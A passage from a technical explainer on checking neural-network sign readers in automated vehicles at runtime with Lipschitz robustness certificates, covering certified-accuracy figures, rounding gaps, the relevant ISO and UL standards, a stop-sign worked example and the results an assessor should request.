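| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% | 19 hours |

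The column of wrong answers can be calculated from the two columns before it. On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the images that passed a formally verified check were misclassified. The certifier worked correctly in every case, but the network classified only 57.7% of all images correctly.

Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, including the time to read and print text, whatever the size of the network. The one-off calculation is the bottleneck. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (added constants), which excludes convolutional networks. An unverified method with a more capable network correctly classifies and certifies 78.1% of CIFAR-10 images at the same distance, more than twice as many as this program.

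A gap also remains between the proof and the running network. The proof describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the car's processor rounds at every step. Suppose a developer can show that rounding never moves any score by more than η. The margin could then be off by 2η for the received frame and by another 2η for an altered one, so the test would have to become

margin > ε × L + 4η.

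If ε × L is 0.6 and η is 0.001, the required margin rises only from 0.6 to 0.604. The hard part is proving a value of η for a deep network, which Tobler and colleagues leave to future research. Many vehicle processors also run networks with 8-bit numbers to save time, which makes the rounding much coarser. A certificate for the original network does not automatically cover this compressed version. Hawkins lists a requirement that developers identify the differences between the development and target environments and assess their effect on safety.

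Fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier proofs obsolete, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. Every software update that alters the network therefore needs new Lipschitz constants and a new threshold. A simple safeguard is to store the constants with a hash of the weights they were computed for, so that the check flags every frame if the hash does not match the network in use.

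### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network that misreads a noisy sign may be working as its developers built it. In that case, the error falls under ISO 21448. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work correctly but inadequately, including hazards from the limits of perception. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex section on machine learning in ISO 21448.

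ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for the standard to set detailed requirements on the product or process, so developers have to build an assurance argument for each project. One clause covers measures during operation, such as technical safety measures, field data collection and regular re-evaluation of the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also counts runtime monitoring of the AI's behaviour among the activities in the standard's safety lifecycle.

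An annex gives examples of suitable measures. In ISO's August 2024 draft, its headings include out-of-distribution data, robust learning, monitoring multiple scores and monitoring the environment. None of them refers to a robustness check on each input. The annex is also informative, which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

ISO/TS 5083 applies to vehicles that drive themselves under defined conditions, whether or not a person is ready to take over. It includes field monitoring among the activities after deployment, and its annex on AI, which is also informative, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. In the specification, a fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of an incident when a trip should not continue.

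UL's *Intent and key principles* describes UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, as technology neutral, so the standard does not prescribe a particular kind of monitor. According to its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case. A principal contributor to the standard explains in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that it also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer's own company.

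None of these documents appears to require a robustness proof for each input. A developer can still use one as evidence, and can use UL 4600's methods to test its value on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how the standard requires developers to collect possible violations of their safety claims, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For a sign reader, one indicator could be how often an answer that the check accepts at 60 metres differs from the answer at 15 metres, where the sign is much easier to read. Each disagreement is probably an error that the check missed, and nobody has to label the frames to find it. The indicator would miss signs that the network misreads the same way at both distances.

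*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its own runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The paper links this to decomposition, in which two parts of a system share a strict safety requirement so that each can meet a less strict one. The two parts must be sufficiently independent. A Lipschitz check is a poor candidate for decomposition because it uses the network's own scores, so a memory fault that corrupts the scores could cause errors in both the network's output and the check. A monitor that checks lidar evidence instead of the camera network's output has a better claim to independence.

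### A worked example with stop signs

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects stop signs. The network must correctly detect a sign in 95% of the frames where one is on the car's path within 80 metres. At 15 metres a second and 10 frames a second, the car records about 53 frames over that distance, so the network must miss the sign in fewer than three of them on average.

This means a robustness check can flag few frames. If a flagged frame counts as a missed sign, flags and detection errors together must stay below 5%. The easily certified sign classifier of Lorenz and colleagues would have flagged 16.8% of ordinary test images, even though its signs were already cropped from the scene. A developer would have to flag far fewer frames or show that the car can tolerate more frames without an answer because later frames or a map supply it.

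The example has a place for such a check. A program ahead of the network may reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection can trigger a safe state in the vehicle. A flag from a robustness check could do the same. Hawkins, however, shows robustness only offline. The selected network meets the required score of 0.9 for mean average precision, a combined measure of missed, false and misplaced detections, until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. The aim was to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, but establishing that would also require measuring human performance in the same haze.

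### Evidence from vehicles

There is no public evidence that any driving stack computes a robustness radius for each frame. The main experiments with certified radii used stored images, and the fastest results on street scenes came from a data-centre processor. Manufacturers publish little about their internal monitors, so one could be using such a check without outsiders knowing.

Related prototypes use other kinds of evidence. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor on a model car that compares the objects found by the camera with those found by lidar. It can reveal an object that one sensor missed, but it does not test whether a small change would alter either result. Cheng's race-track monitor is closer in method to a per-frame robustness check, but it computes its interval bounds before the drive. These prototypes show that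 perception monitors can run in small vehicles, but not that a program could certify a full driving detector's output before the next frame arrives.

### Results to request from the developer

Before accepting the check as evidence, an assessor should ask for five results:

1. **The certified ratio in each driving condition.** *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually take no account of how often each condition occurs. Suppose the check certifies 95% of frames on dry days and 60% on rainy nights. If nine frames in ten come from dry days, the average is 91.5%, which hides how often the car would need its fallback in the rain.

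2. **Missed errors among accepted frames.** The developer should report the error rate among these frames with an upper confidence limit. Finding no errors in 3,000 independent accepted frames shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

3. **False fallbacks per hour.** Hawkins points out that an unnecessary stop can lead to a rear-end collision. To show at 95% confidence that false fallbacks occur less than once in 100 hours, a developer needs about 300 hours of representative driving without one.

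4. **Worst-case checking time.** The developer should measure it on the car's own processor while all the other software is running. The longest time observed in a test is not a guaranteed maximum, so the assessor also needs the time limit at which the car flags an unfinished check and the share of frames that reach it.

5. **Results on frames recorded after the threshold was fixed.** The developer should freeze the network, the checker, ε and the threshold, then repeat the other measurements on new drives. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the verification data. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, those drives become development data, and the final test needs new ones.
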